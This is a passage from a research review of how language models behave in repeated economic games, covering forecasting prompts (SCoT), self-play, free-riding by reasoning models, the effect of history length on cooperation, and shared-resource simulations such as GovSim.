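Two later studies used SCoT in settings that differed from GPT-4's original test, which was ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes against an alternating partner. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, newer models used it against opponents whose interests conflicted with theirs. Kang had copies of one small model play each other for at least 200 rounds. No published study appears to have repeated the original test with a newer model using SCoT, or to have compared SCoT with a reasoning model in the Battle of the Sexes.

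### Outguessing an opponent

In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The published averages imply that the employee earns 50 cents for working when the employer inspects or shirking when it doesn't, and nothing otherwise. The employer prefers to inspect when the employee shirks and not to inspect when the employee works, so each player tries to predict the other's choice.

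In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, language models and 67 people played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a computer program that learned from the employee's choices and accounted for how its choices would shape the employee's expectations. The researchers ran three models about 50 times with each prompt, at a temperature of zero, and showed them only the last ten rounds. GPT-5, a reasoning model, played 100 times with only the base prompt. The table gives average earnings per round in cents.

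| Player | Base prompt | SCoT | Forecasts under SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – | – |
| People | about 27 | – | – |

SCoT raised every model's earnings by 7 to 9 cents a round, but all three had earned much less under the base prompt than they would have by choosing at random. An employee who tossed a coin to decide whether to work or shirk would average 25 cents a round whatever the employer did. Under the base prompt, DeepSeek shirked in almost 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95%, so the program could easily learn when to inspect. Under SCoT, DeepSeek worked in 40% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 47%.

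Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the models becoming harder to predict. DeepSeek's forecasts were no better than chance, and it earned what random play would have earned. Gemini's forecasts were worse than chance, and it earned less than random play would have. Only GPT-4.1 clearly benefited from predicting its opponent, which accounts for about 3 of the 9 cents it gained. The researchers attribute the improvement to better prediction of the opponent, but a control prompt that told the models to vary their choices might have produced most of it.

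Unpredictability helps a player in the inspection game, but in the Battle of the Sexes it makes the player's choice harder to match. A large gain in the inspection game is therefore weak evidence that the same model would coordinate better.

The researchers also fitted mathematical models of learning to the choices. Under the base prompt, the best fit for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 was a model that repeats successful moves and ignores the opponent, although it reproduced their play poorly. With SCoT, the best fit for DeepSeek was fictitious play. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini, it was a model in which the player also considers how its own moves affect the opponent's expectations. The language models' choices depended more on the opponent's past moves under SCoT, but DeepSeek and Gemini could still mispredict the opponent's moves.

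GPT-5 earned roughly as much without SCoT as GPT-4.1 did with it, and neither differed significantly from people. So prompting an ordinary model to forecast may get it to do some of what a reasoning model does unprompted. The results from rock-paper-scissors support this less well. DeepSeek and GPT-5 played 40 rounds against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. DeepSeek's average score was about the same with SCoT as without it, but with SCoT its score fell only half as steeply when opponents reasoned further ahead. It must therefore have done worse with SCoT against the simplest program and better against the most sophisticated one. GPT-5 outscored DeepSeek, with or without SCoT, against every program, and it also outscored people.

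### Two hundred rounds of self-play

Kang's experiments come closer to the original question because they include the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played each other with the base prompt, with SCoT or with PS-BR, the method that identifies a partner's whole strategy and plans ahead. Each pair played 200 rounds, and from then on each round had a 0.75 probability of being followed by another. Kang ran each combination of game and method 20 times.

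The other three games come from economics:

- In Promo, two firms choose between a regular price, a promotion and a price war. They do well by taking turns to run promotions, but the firm charging the regular price would earn more in that round by running one too.
- In Samaritan, a helper decides whether to help a recipient, who decides whether to work. The helper always prefers to help, and a recipient who expects help prefers to shirk.
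- In Lemons, a seller chooses high or low quality while a buyer decides whether to buy. Low quality always pays the seller more in the current round, and the buyer wants to buy only if the quality is high.

Kang measured play in rounds 190 to 200 in two ways. The lenient measure counts a round as a success if the players' moves form an equilibrium of the stage game or belong to a cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. The strict measure counts only moves on a particular cooperative path. For the strict test, Kang described this path in the prompt and told the model to expect its partner to follow it. Kang then repeated both tests without telling the models the payoffs. Each cell below gives the percentage of successful rounds for the base prompt, SCoT and PS-BR, in that order.

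| Game | Any equilibrium, known payoffs | Named path, known payoffs | Any equilibrium, unknown payoffs | Named path, unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 15.0 / 72.7 |
| Promo | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 70.9 / 100 | 0 / 3.6 / 75.9 |
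| Samaritan | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 69.1 / 60.0 / 90.5 | 5.0 / 4.5 / 79.1 |
| Lemons | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 94.5 / 100 / 100 | 10.0 / 5.0 / 75.0 |

#### Reaching any equilibrium

With known payoffs, SCoT reached an equilibrium every time, as we would expect from Kang's theorem about one-step prediction. But the base prompt also did so in four of the five games, including the Battle of the Sexes, so SCoT could not improve on it in those games. The measurements also start at round 190, whereas GPT-4's improvement came within the first ten rounds. If SCoT helped Qwen's players match sooner, these measurements would not show it.

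Lemons is the exception. Under the base prompt, the buyer in every late round must have either bought low quality or refused high quality, because the other two outcomes count as successes. In each case, one of the players could have earned more in that round by changing its move. With Kang's payoffs, the buyer should buy only if it is more than 25% sure that the quality is high, so it needs to forecast the seller's move.

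Reaching an equilibrium may not make the players better off. If SCoT's pairs settled on low quality and no sale, as their failure to follow the cooperative path suggests, both players earned nothing. A deceived buyer loses 1 point while the seller gains 4, so the pair's total could have been higher under the base prompt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lenient measure counts mutual defection the same as mutual cooperation, so a score of 100% is possible even if no one cooperated.

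#### Following a named path

On the strict measure, SCoT and the base prompt both scored zero in every game, while PS-BR missed at most one round in 220. Kang concludes that one-step prediction can't sustain cooperation that depends on later rounds. This explanation fits four of the games well. In Promo, Samaritan, Lemons and the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least one player could gain in the current round by leaving the cooperative path. A SCoT player that correctly predicts its partner will follow the path therefore has a reason to deviate.

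The explanation does not work for the Battle of the Sexes. Kang counts both turn-taking and repeating either matching outcome as cooperative equilibria, and in all of them each player's move is a best response to the other's in every round. A model that relied on the hint would have predicted its partner's move correctly and matched it without considering future rounds.

When payoffs were unknown, players with the base prompt or SCoT matched in every late round, but never on the named path. If both measures come from the same runs, this suggests that the path was not turn-taking. A pair that kept choosing one option would have been on a turn-taking path about half the time, so a score of zero would require all 20 pairs to alternate in exactly the wrong order. More likely, Kang named one fixed match and every pair settled on the other, where accurate forecasts would then have kept them. That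 would be a failure to agree on an equilibrium early in the game, and little evidence of whether SCoT can sustain turn-taking in the Battle of the Sexes. Promo is a clearer test of alternation, and SCoT failed it for the reason Kang gives.

#### When players do not know the payoffs

In the version with unknown payoffs, each player saw both players' moves but only its own points, with random noise added. SCoT did worse than the base prompt at reaching an equilibrium in Promo and Samaritan, and slightly better in Lemons. A correct forecast is less useful to a player who doesn't know what each response will earn. SCoT's best result on the strict measure was 15%, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is what three fully cooperative pairs out of 20 would produce.

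PS-BR still did far better, following the named path in 73% to 79% of rounds, but it had more information about the payoffs. Its program worked with a list of possible payoff tables in which each payoff varied by up to two standard deviations of the noise above or below its true value. The prompts for the other two methods left the payoffs out.

#### What Kang's comparison leaves open

Ordinary code does the planning in PS-BR, so its near-perfect scores with known payoffs show only that Qwen could pick out the strategy it had just been told to expect and that the code could respond to it. They don't show whether Qwen would plan as well by itself.

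Kang turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning in the base condition and added SCoT to that setup, so the experiment does not compare SCoT with a reasoning model used normally. All three methods also included Kang's list of possible strategies. Both players were always copies of the same model, so we don't know how SCoT would do with an unfamiliar partner. For these reasons, the experiment is better evidence about the limits of one-step prediction than about how much SCoT improves coordination.

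### Do models act on their forecasts?

SCoT can only work if a model's forecast influences its move. Yamin and colleagues found that models' choices in probabilistic decision tasks did not match their stated probabilities, which is one reason to doubt that it does. Kang also cites a 2026 study of risky choices by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, who found that models departed far from maximizing expected payoff, in ways that depended on the model and the prompt. Kang infers that we should not treat a stated probability as a belief that the model will act on.

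Neither of these findings comes from a repeated game, but the inspection game offers some indirect evidence about SCoT itself. An employee who always best-responds to its forecast wins exactly the rounds it forecasts correctly. Under SCoT, GPT-4.1 forecast better than chance and earned more than 25 cents, DeepSeek was at chance and earned almost exactly 25, and Gemini was below chance and earned less. We would expect this pattern if all three models usually acted on their forecasts.

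The same pattern exposes a risk, because a model that follows a bad forecast does badly, while one that ignores it may still do reasonably well by making its usual move. Researchers could measure how closely models follow their forecasts by counting how often each move is a best response to the forecast that preceded it. Any experiment with SCoT already records both moves and forecasts, so the count would require no extra data. It would also separate models that forecast poorly from models that disregard good forecasts.

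### How other models play without SCoT

SCoT's potential benefit also depends on how well a model coordinates without it. *FAIRGAME* (2025) presents a framework for running games between language models, including a repeated Battle of the Sexes in several languages. Every model coordinated better as the rounds went on. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Mistral Large often failed to coordinate and Llama 3.1 405B usually failed. So not all models shared GPT-4's difficulty, and a prompt that helps Llama coordinate might not help Claude.

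Letting players talk, which might seem simpler than asking them to guess, had mixed results in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025). GPT-4o coordinated less well in the Battle of the Sexes when the players could communicate. It went from almost always mismatching to matching moderately often without messages, but improved only slightly with them. Communication consistently helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

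The largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 38 games and 25 models from seven developers. The prompts follow Akata and colleagues' format, but no condition uses SCoT. Models coordinated between 62% and 85% of the time. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Affonso interprets this as models converging in coordination but diverging in cooperation. The difference is real, but the coordination figure is rough. It averages six games, including two versions of the Battle of the Sexes and matching pennies, in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. A range of 23 percentage points also leaves plenty of room for differences in any single game, so the average doesn't show whether today's models take turns.

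The overall cooperation rates are also not strictly comparable across models. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other as well as scripted partners. Nine frontier models played only scripted partners, with one trial for each combination. A model that returns cooperation will look more cooperative if its partners cooperate more. The models' responses to a partner's previous move are more informative than the overall rates.

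| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects | Cooperates in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | – |

These differences affect whether SCoT could increase cooperation, as it may have done when GPT-4 played with people. A model like Claude Opus 4.6 might well cooperate if it predicts that its partner will. Gemini 3 Pro would probably do the same in the early rounds, but it defected every time in the last round, which suggests that the known ending affects its choice. The prediction would hardly matter for GPT-5 Nano. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated *more* after its partner had defected, so a partner that expected it to return favours would predict its moves badly.

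A result for one version of a model may not hold for the next, and newer models are not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Size and training changed along with the generation, so the cause of either trend is unclear from these figures.

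Built-in reasoning made little difference in the two closest comparisons. The ordinary and thinking versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate, just under 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%. These results fit the argument that thinking harder about a social dilemma does not by itself give models a reason to cooperate.

Even models released together can play differently. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports how language models played the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns either stopping and keeping 75% of a shared sum or passing the decision to the other player. GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B stopped at almost every opportunity, while GPT-5.4-Mini and Llama-3.3-70B were less likely to stop at some later ones. A player deciding whether to pass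 would therefore need to know which model it was playing against.

### What a partner will find natural

In a repeated game, a model can predict its partner's next move from earlier ones. In the first round, it has to guess which option the partner will find natural, and recent models often predict the one they would pick themselves.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game that has no conflict of interest. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob for free by turning a light on or off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that he sees the animal himself. Bob then guesses the animal, and both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points in total. Signalling is better only if Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob will read the light correctly, and she has no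 reason to be that sure because the players have never agreed on a code.

Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, correctly described any code as arbitrary, then chose "light on" to mean cat and explained why this was the usual reading. GPT-5.2, as Bob, chose dog as the natural reading of the same signal. Both models reasoned about their partner but were overconfident in the result. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed.

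Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy did not help, even though any habit they shared would have worked as a code. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had almost always removed the wall when they saw a dog, but did so only about half the time once told they were playing a copy. The models had no stable sense of what was natural, though they behaved as if they did. SCoT alone would not fix this, because a confident but mistaken forecast leads to the same error.

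More reasoning made Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini worse because they more often imagined a shared code that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, however, removed the wall more often when they reasoned more. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2, so we can't assume that newer models have solved the problem.

Aharon and colleagues found a similarly weak effect of reasoning when they paired two open models with recorded human choices in their disk-dividing game. With a plain prompt, the larger model averaged 28.5 points and the person 32.0. Telling the model to be greedy lowered both averages, to 27.3 and 31.5, while a cooperative prompt raised them slightly, to 29.1 and 32.9.

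Telling the model to choose what humans would find most salient is closer to SCoT, because the model has to consider how the choice looks to a person. The instruction raised the person's average to 33.3 with the larger model and left the model's almost unchanged. With the smaller model, the person's average rose from 18.8 to 26.4 while the model's fell from 28.5 to 24.3. As in GPT-4's games with stubborn partners, coordination improved partly because the model gave way. But the human choices were fixed in advance, so the experiment can't show whether people would have given way in return.

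Aharon and colleagues also found that models from the same family coordinated better in the games without conflict, because their answers were less varied. Self-play can therefore make a model look better at anticipating others than it is.

The effect of prompting a model to reason about its partner's beliefs also depends on whether the model can do so. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) tested coordination when players had the same information and when they didn't. Weaker models told to reason about each other's beliefs often did so incoherently, contradicting the information in the prompt about who knew what. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B consistently reasoned coherently and made choices that followed from their reasoning. Weaker models sometimes used superficial cues to coordinate when both players had the same information, but these cues were less useful when the players knew different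 things.

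## Groups, shared resources and public goods

In a public goods game, each player decides whether to contribute to a pool that benefits everyone equally, including those who contributed nothing. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-player version. Each player starts the round with 1 point and either contributes it or keeps it. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally, so each contributed point gives every player half a point, including the one who contributed it.

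| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1.5 | 2 |

Keeping the point earns half a point more than contributing it in every row, so a player that follows SCoT keeps its point whatever it predicts the others will do. If all three players do this, each ends the round with 1 point instead of the 1.5 they would have had if all had contributed.

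In a public goods game with N players and a multiplier of m, each point a player contributes returns m/N points to that player. The player loses points by contributing if m is less than N, but the group as a whole gains if m is more than 1.

Forecasting the other players' choices matters even less in this game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a partly generous player might cooperate only if it expected cooperation. Here, a contribution lowers the giver's score by half a point and raises the group's total by half a point, however many others contribute. A player that puts a weight α on its own points and 1 − α on the total should therefore contribute if α is below 0.5 and keep its point if α is above 0.5, whatever it expects the others to do.

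Forecasts matter if a player wants to contribute only when others do, or if the game continues. Suppose all three players contribute until someone keeps a point, and then nobody contributes again. Contributing is at least as good as keeping whenever the probability of another round is 0.5 or more. But to recognize this, a player must consider how the others will react later, which SCoT does not prompt it to do.

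### When reasoning leads to free-riding

None of the experiments in this section used SCoT. Several tested whether models cooperate less when they reason more, which is a concern for any technique that adds a reasoning step.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title and question from a 2012 study by David Rand and colleagues, which found that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. Researchers still dispute how to interpret that finding. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a single round of a four-player game in which each player had 100 points. The program doubled the pool and divided it equally, so a contribution returned half its value to the giver.

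When asked directly, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Requiring it to write five or six reasoning steps before its answer reduced cooperation by about 60%, and with 15 steps the cooperation rate was 33%. In one trial, the model clarified its objective, compared the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, and finally considered uncertainty and how to ensure its self-interest, although the game prompt had not told it to be self-interested.

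In a separate test, Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and respond again. Cooperation fell by 57.7%. This result is harder to interpret because asking for another answer may imply that the first was wrong. Also, if a model nearly always contributes at first, changing its answer will usually mean cooperating less. A control condition that asked for a second answer without mentioning outcomes would have helped.

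They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's result first, then the reasoning model's. In the Dictator Game, the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none.

| Models compared | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates | Public goods: contributes | Dictator Game: average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
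| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |

In the Dictator Game, there is no partner's move to predict, yet the reasoning versions still gave less in all four comparisons. Pessimism about what partners would do might explain some of their defection in the other games, but it can't explain why they gave less in this one.

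Claude is the cleanest comparison because Li and Shirado switched extended thinking on and off in one model. The other pairs are separate releases, which Li and Shirado assume had similar underlying training. Claude's cooperation fell by only 4 to 6 percentage points in the two games with binary choices, which fits Affonso's later finding that thinking made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the list of reasoning steps had a large effect on GPT-4o with no change of model, so training differences can't be the whole explanation, and written reasoning evidently affects some models much more than others.

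The remaining three games measured whether models would pay to punish someone who had behaved selfishly. After seeing one participant take points from another, GPT-4o paid to punish the taker in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. Gemini's reasoning version also punished less than its non-reasoning version. For DeepSeek and Claude, the reasoning version punished less in some games and more in others, so the evidence about punishment is weaker than the evidence about giving.

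#### Mixing the two kinds of model

Li and Shirado next had groups of four agents play ten rounds of the public goods game, without telling the agents how long it would last. They tested every mix of GPT-4o and o1, running each 100 times. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate, while groups of only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time.

In groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, GPT-4o started with a cooperation rate of 95% and o1 with 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 cooperated more, until the group's overall rate was below 50%. Within mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents because they benefited from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Each operator would gain by switching its own agent to o1 but would reduce the group's earnings, so choosing a model poses the same dilemma as the original game.

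Li and Shirado report average earnings of 3,932 points for the all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for the all-o1 groups, a fivefold difference. Total earnings could not differ that much, because players who never contribute still have 100 points each per round, and full cooperation only doubles that. The figures make sense as each group's gain over keeping everything. Four players who always contribute gain 400 points a round, or 4,000 over ten rounds, so 740 corresponds to a cooperation rate of 18.5%. Counting the points they started with, the GPT-4o groups ended up with roughly 1.7 times as much as the o1 groups.

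#### Free-riding when groups can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a larger game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to contribute, and the program multiplied contributions by 1.6. If all seven agents were in the same group, each contributed token returned 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it.

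Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group that allows rewards and punishments and one that does not. Members of the first group can spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away. Every agent also has 20 tokens a round that it can spend on rewards and punishments or keep. If everyone cooperates fully and nobody spends tokens on sanctions, each agent earns 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if everyone free-rides.

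The table counts an agent as a free rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
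| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

All four ordinary models contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. Llama contributed about as much as people did in the 2006 experiment that inspired the design, which was 18.3 tokens. Most results are averages over five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one run each. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tested Llama and o1-mini with different game parameters and with a prompt written as a story, and the contrast between the two models largely remained.

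Their title names reasoning as the cause, but two details complicate that. First, the prompts asked every model to explain its decisions, and the prompt for choosing a group told it to reason deeply. Llama therefore wrote out its reasoning too and still contributed almost everything, so the comparison is between models trained to reason at length and models without that training. Second, o3-mini's average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, although the single run at high effort was unstable.

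Higher contributions did not raise the high-effort agents' payoffs. Without punishment, an average contribution of 12.6 tokens should have produced a payoff of about 47.5, so the group must have lost around 10 tokens per agent per round to punishment. The agents would have earned more if none of them had contributed or punished.

The reasoning SCoT calls for can lead to free-riding even when the forecast is correct. In one published explanation, o1-mini wrote that the others had been contributing around 10 tokens and were unlikely to contribute more without sanctions, so contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. Llama's published explanation instead focused on how a large contribution might influence the others' later rewards and punishments.

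Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify thousands of such explanations. Agents in groups that grew more cooperative appealed to cooperation 63 percentage points more often than agents in groups where contributions collapsed. The explanations match the agents' behaviour but may not reveal its cause, since a model that has chosen to contribute will naturally describe its choice as cooperative.

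### How much of the past agents see

In a repeated game, agents can use the history in their prompts to predict each other's moves, so a longer history might help them anticipate each other better and cooperate more. Liu and colleagues tested this with seven open models in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the one who names the lower price gets a bonus. Copies of the same model played up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. The prompt included this probability and an instruction to maximize long-run payoff.

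The experimenters varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. They also ran every combination with a prompt that asked only for the move, without written reasoning. These are the percentages of contributions in the public goods game.

| Model | 2 rounds visible, with reasoning | 80 rounds visible, with reasoning | 80 rounds visible, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
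| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.6 | 45.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.9 | 50.3 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.0 | 53.0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.5 | 5.2 | 13.8 |

Six of the seven models contributed less when they could see more, although Qwen's contributions barely fell. Across all the games, Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as showing this "memory curse". The label covers both large and small declines. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 93% to 7%, while Mistral fell only from 38% to 35%. Some models also cooperated fully in one game and hardly at all in another, so we can't call a model immune without specifying the game.

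The likely mechanism is how long defections stay in the prompt. With a two-round history, a defection disappears after two more rounds and the players can start afresh, whereas with an 80-round history, the defection and any retaliation remain visible for 80 rounds, and every new defection adds to the record.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the length or the content of the history was responsible by keeping 80 rounds in the trust game prompt but replacing 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 7% to 97% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 10% to 84% for Gemma. The gains were smaller for GPT-OSS-20B, from 3% to 36%, and Mistral, from 35% to 45%. The content therefore mattered a great deal. Most of the benefit disappeared when the prompt contained 40 real rounds instead of two.

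The agents cooperated more with the false history, even though it made their information about each other less accurate. These models seem to behave like conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect others to, although they may just be continuing the pattern in the history they are given. Accurate forecasts can keep conditional cooperators defecting, because each sees a long record of defection, correctly predicts more of it, and defects.

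#### The effect of writing out the reasoning

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning generally makes the decline worse. In their most striking example, the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it. But for their examples, they chose the game with the largest drop for each model. Across all 28 combinations of model and game at that history length, reasoning lowered cooperation in 17, raised it in four and made no difference in seven. Average cooperation was about 50% with reasoning and 60% without.

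The tendency is real but has large exceptions. Gemma never contributed to the public pool without reasoning, but did so 53% of the time with it. Reasoning also raised Llama 4 Scout's cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma from 67% to 100%, although the rate without reasoning varied greatly between runs.

The content of the models' written reasoning may matter more than its presence. Liu and colleagues counted words in 378,000 reasoning texts and found that models shown longer histories wrote less about trust and mutual benefit, but mentioned risk, betrayal and punishment about as often. GPT-OSS-20B's use of words about trust and mutual benefit fell by 57%. The researchers also compared forward-looking words such as "future" and "reputation" with words about risk and past patterns. With 80 rounds visible, forward-looking words made up 50% of the combined total where cooperation had survived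 and 34% where it had not.

Counting words can't establish what caused the choices, but the difference fits the theory, because cooperation in a repeated dilemma depends on continuation value. A model could write at length about what the others will do next without considering how its own move will change what they do later.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

The best-known test of universalization prompts is in GovSim, a simulation of shared resources that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately decide how much to catch. The program then reveals the catches, the agents talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

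The five agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each. Each agent would then catch 120 tons over the 12 months of the simulation, compared with 20 tons if they empty the lake at once. Even a selfish agent therefore has a strong reason to preserve the stock, provided that the others don't destroy it.

However, small mistakes grow quickly if nobody adjusts to them. Suppose one agent takes 11 tons in the first month, and after that everyone takes 10. The lake starts the second month with 98 tons, and the shortfall then doubles every month. The stock falls to 96, 92, 84, 68 and then 36 tons, which is not enough for the catch in month 7, so the agents empty the lake.

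Most models failed at this. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times each with the lake, a shared pasture and a polluted river, which all follow the same mathematics. GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen 110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The other eight models in the main comparison never did, and several of them emptied the resource in the first month of every run. These models are all old now, so the rates are better evidence of what makes the task hard than of what current models can do.

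Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures to models not working out how their catches would affect the group in the long term. Their remedy was universalization, which Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) had studied in moral psychology as a way people judge actions in social dilemmas. It suits actions that do little harm if one person takes them and a great deal if everyone does. For example, one agent taking 15 tons from a full lake would do little harm, but if all five agents did so, the remaining 25 tons would double to only 50.

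Piatti and colleagues report that universalization made the resource last significantly longer. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each agent receives a prompt stating that the shared resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount, and the program fills in the sustainable amount. The agent therefore receives a number it might have miscalculated. It could do better because it considered the moral question, because it now knew the right number, or both. A control prompt that stated the number without mentioning "everyone" would separate these explanations.

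The number also solves a coordination problem. Agents who all want to save the lake could still divide the 50 tons in many ways. If each agent imagines everyone taking the same amount, all five arrive at an equal share. This works in GovSim because the agents, unlike the players in the Battle of the Sexes, have identical positions and want the same thing.

There is some evidence that anticipating others helps too. Piatti and colleagues separately tested models on forming beliefs about other agents, and the scores correlated at 0.83 with how long the resource survived. Forecasts are useful in this game because an agent that expects the others to take 45 tons knows that it can safely take only 5. But more capable models tend to do better on everything, so the correlation doesn't show that prompting a weak model for a forecast would prevent the resource from collapsing. Communication had a more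 direct effect, reducing overuse by 21%. Most of the agents' conversation was negotiation.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used an instruction much closer to SCoT. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents did not have to give anything up. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), each group had ten agents. They did not know the size of their group or what the others had guessed. After each attempt, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

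This is difficult for identical agents. If the target is 47 and all ten choose 5, the total of 50 is too high. If all ten then choose 4, the total of 40 is too low, and they go back to 5. Ten agents that always choose the same number can only reach multiples of ten. To reach 47, some have to change their choice while others keep theirs, but they are not told who should do which.

In one condition, the prompt told agents to think about what the others might do. These agents' contributions differed but fitted together to serve the target, a pattern that Riedl's 2026 paper calls goal-directed complementarity. Riedl detected it with information decomposition, a mathematical method that separates what each agent's behaviour reveals on its own from what only their combined behaviour reveals. He also interprets the instruction as making the group's behaviour more stable.

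Performance improved only when the agents both differed from one another and worked as a group. The instruction to consider others was therefore useful as part of a division of labour, but the result doesn't show that it is enough by itself. The instruction also left out two parts of SCoT, because it didn't require a specific forecast of what others would do or include that forecast in a separate question about the agent's own move. An agent that doesn't know how many others there are could hardly make an exact forecast.

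### Unfamiliar partners

Most of these groups consisted of copies of one model, which makes it easier for agents to share habits. Li and Shirado's mixed groups are an exception, and their results depended heavily on which models played together. GPT-4o's high cooperation rate fell as the share of o1 agents grew.

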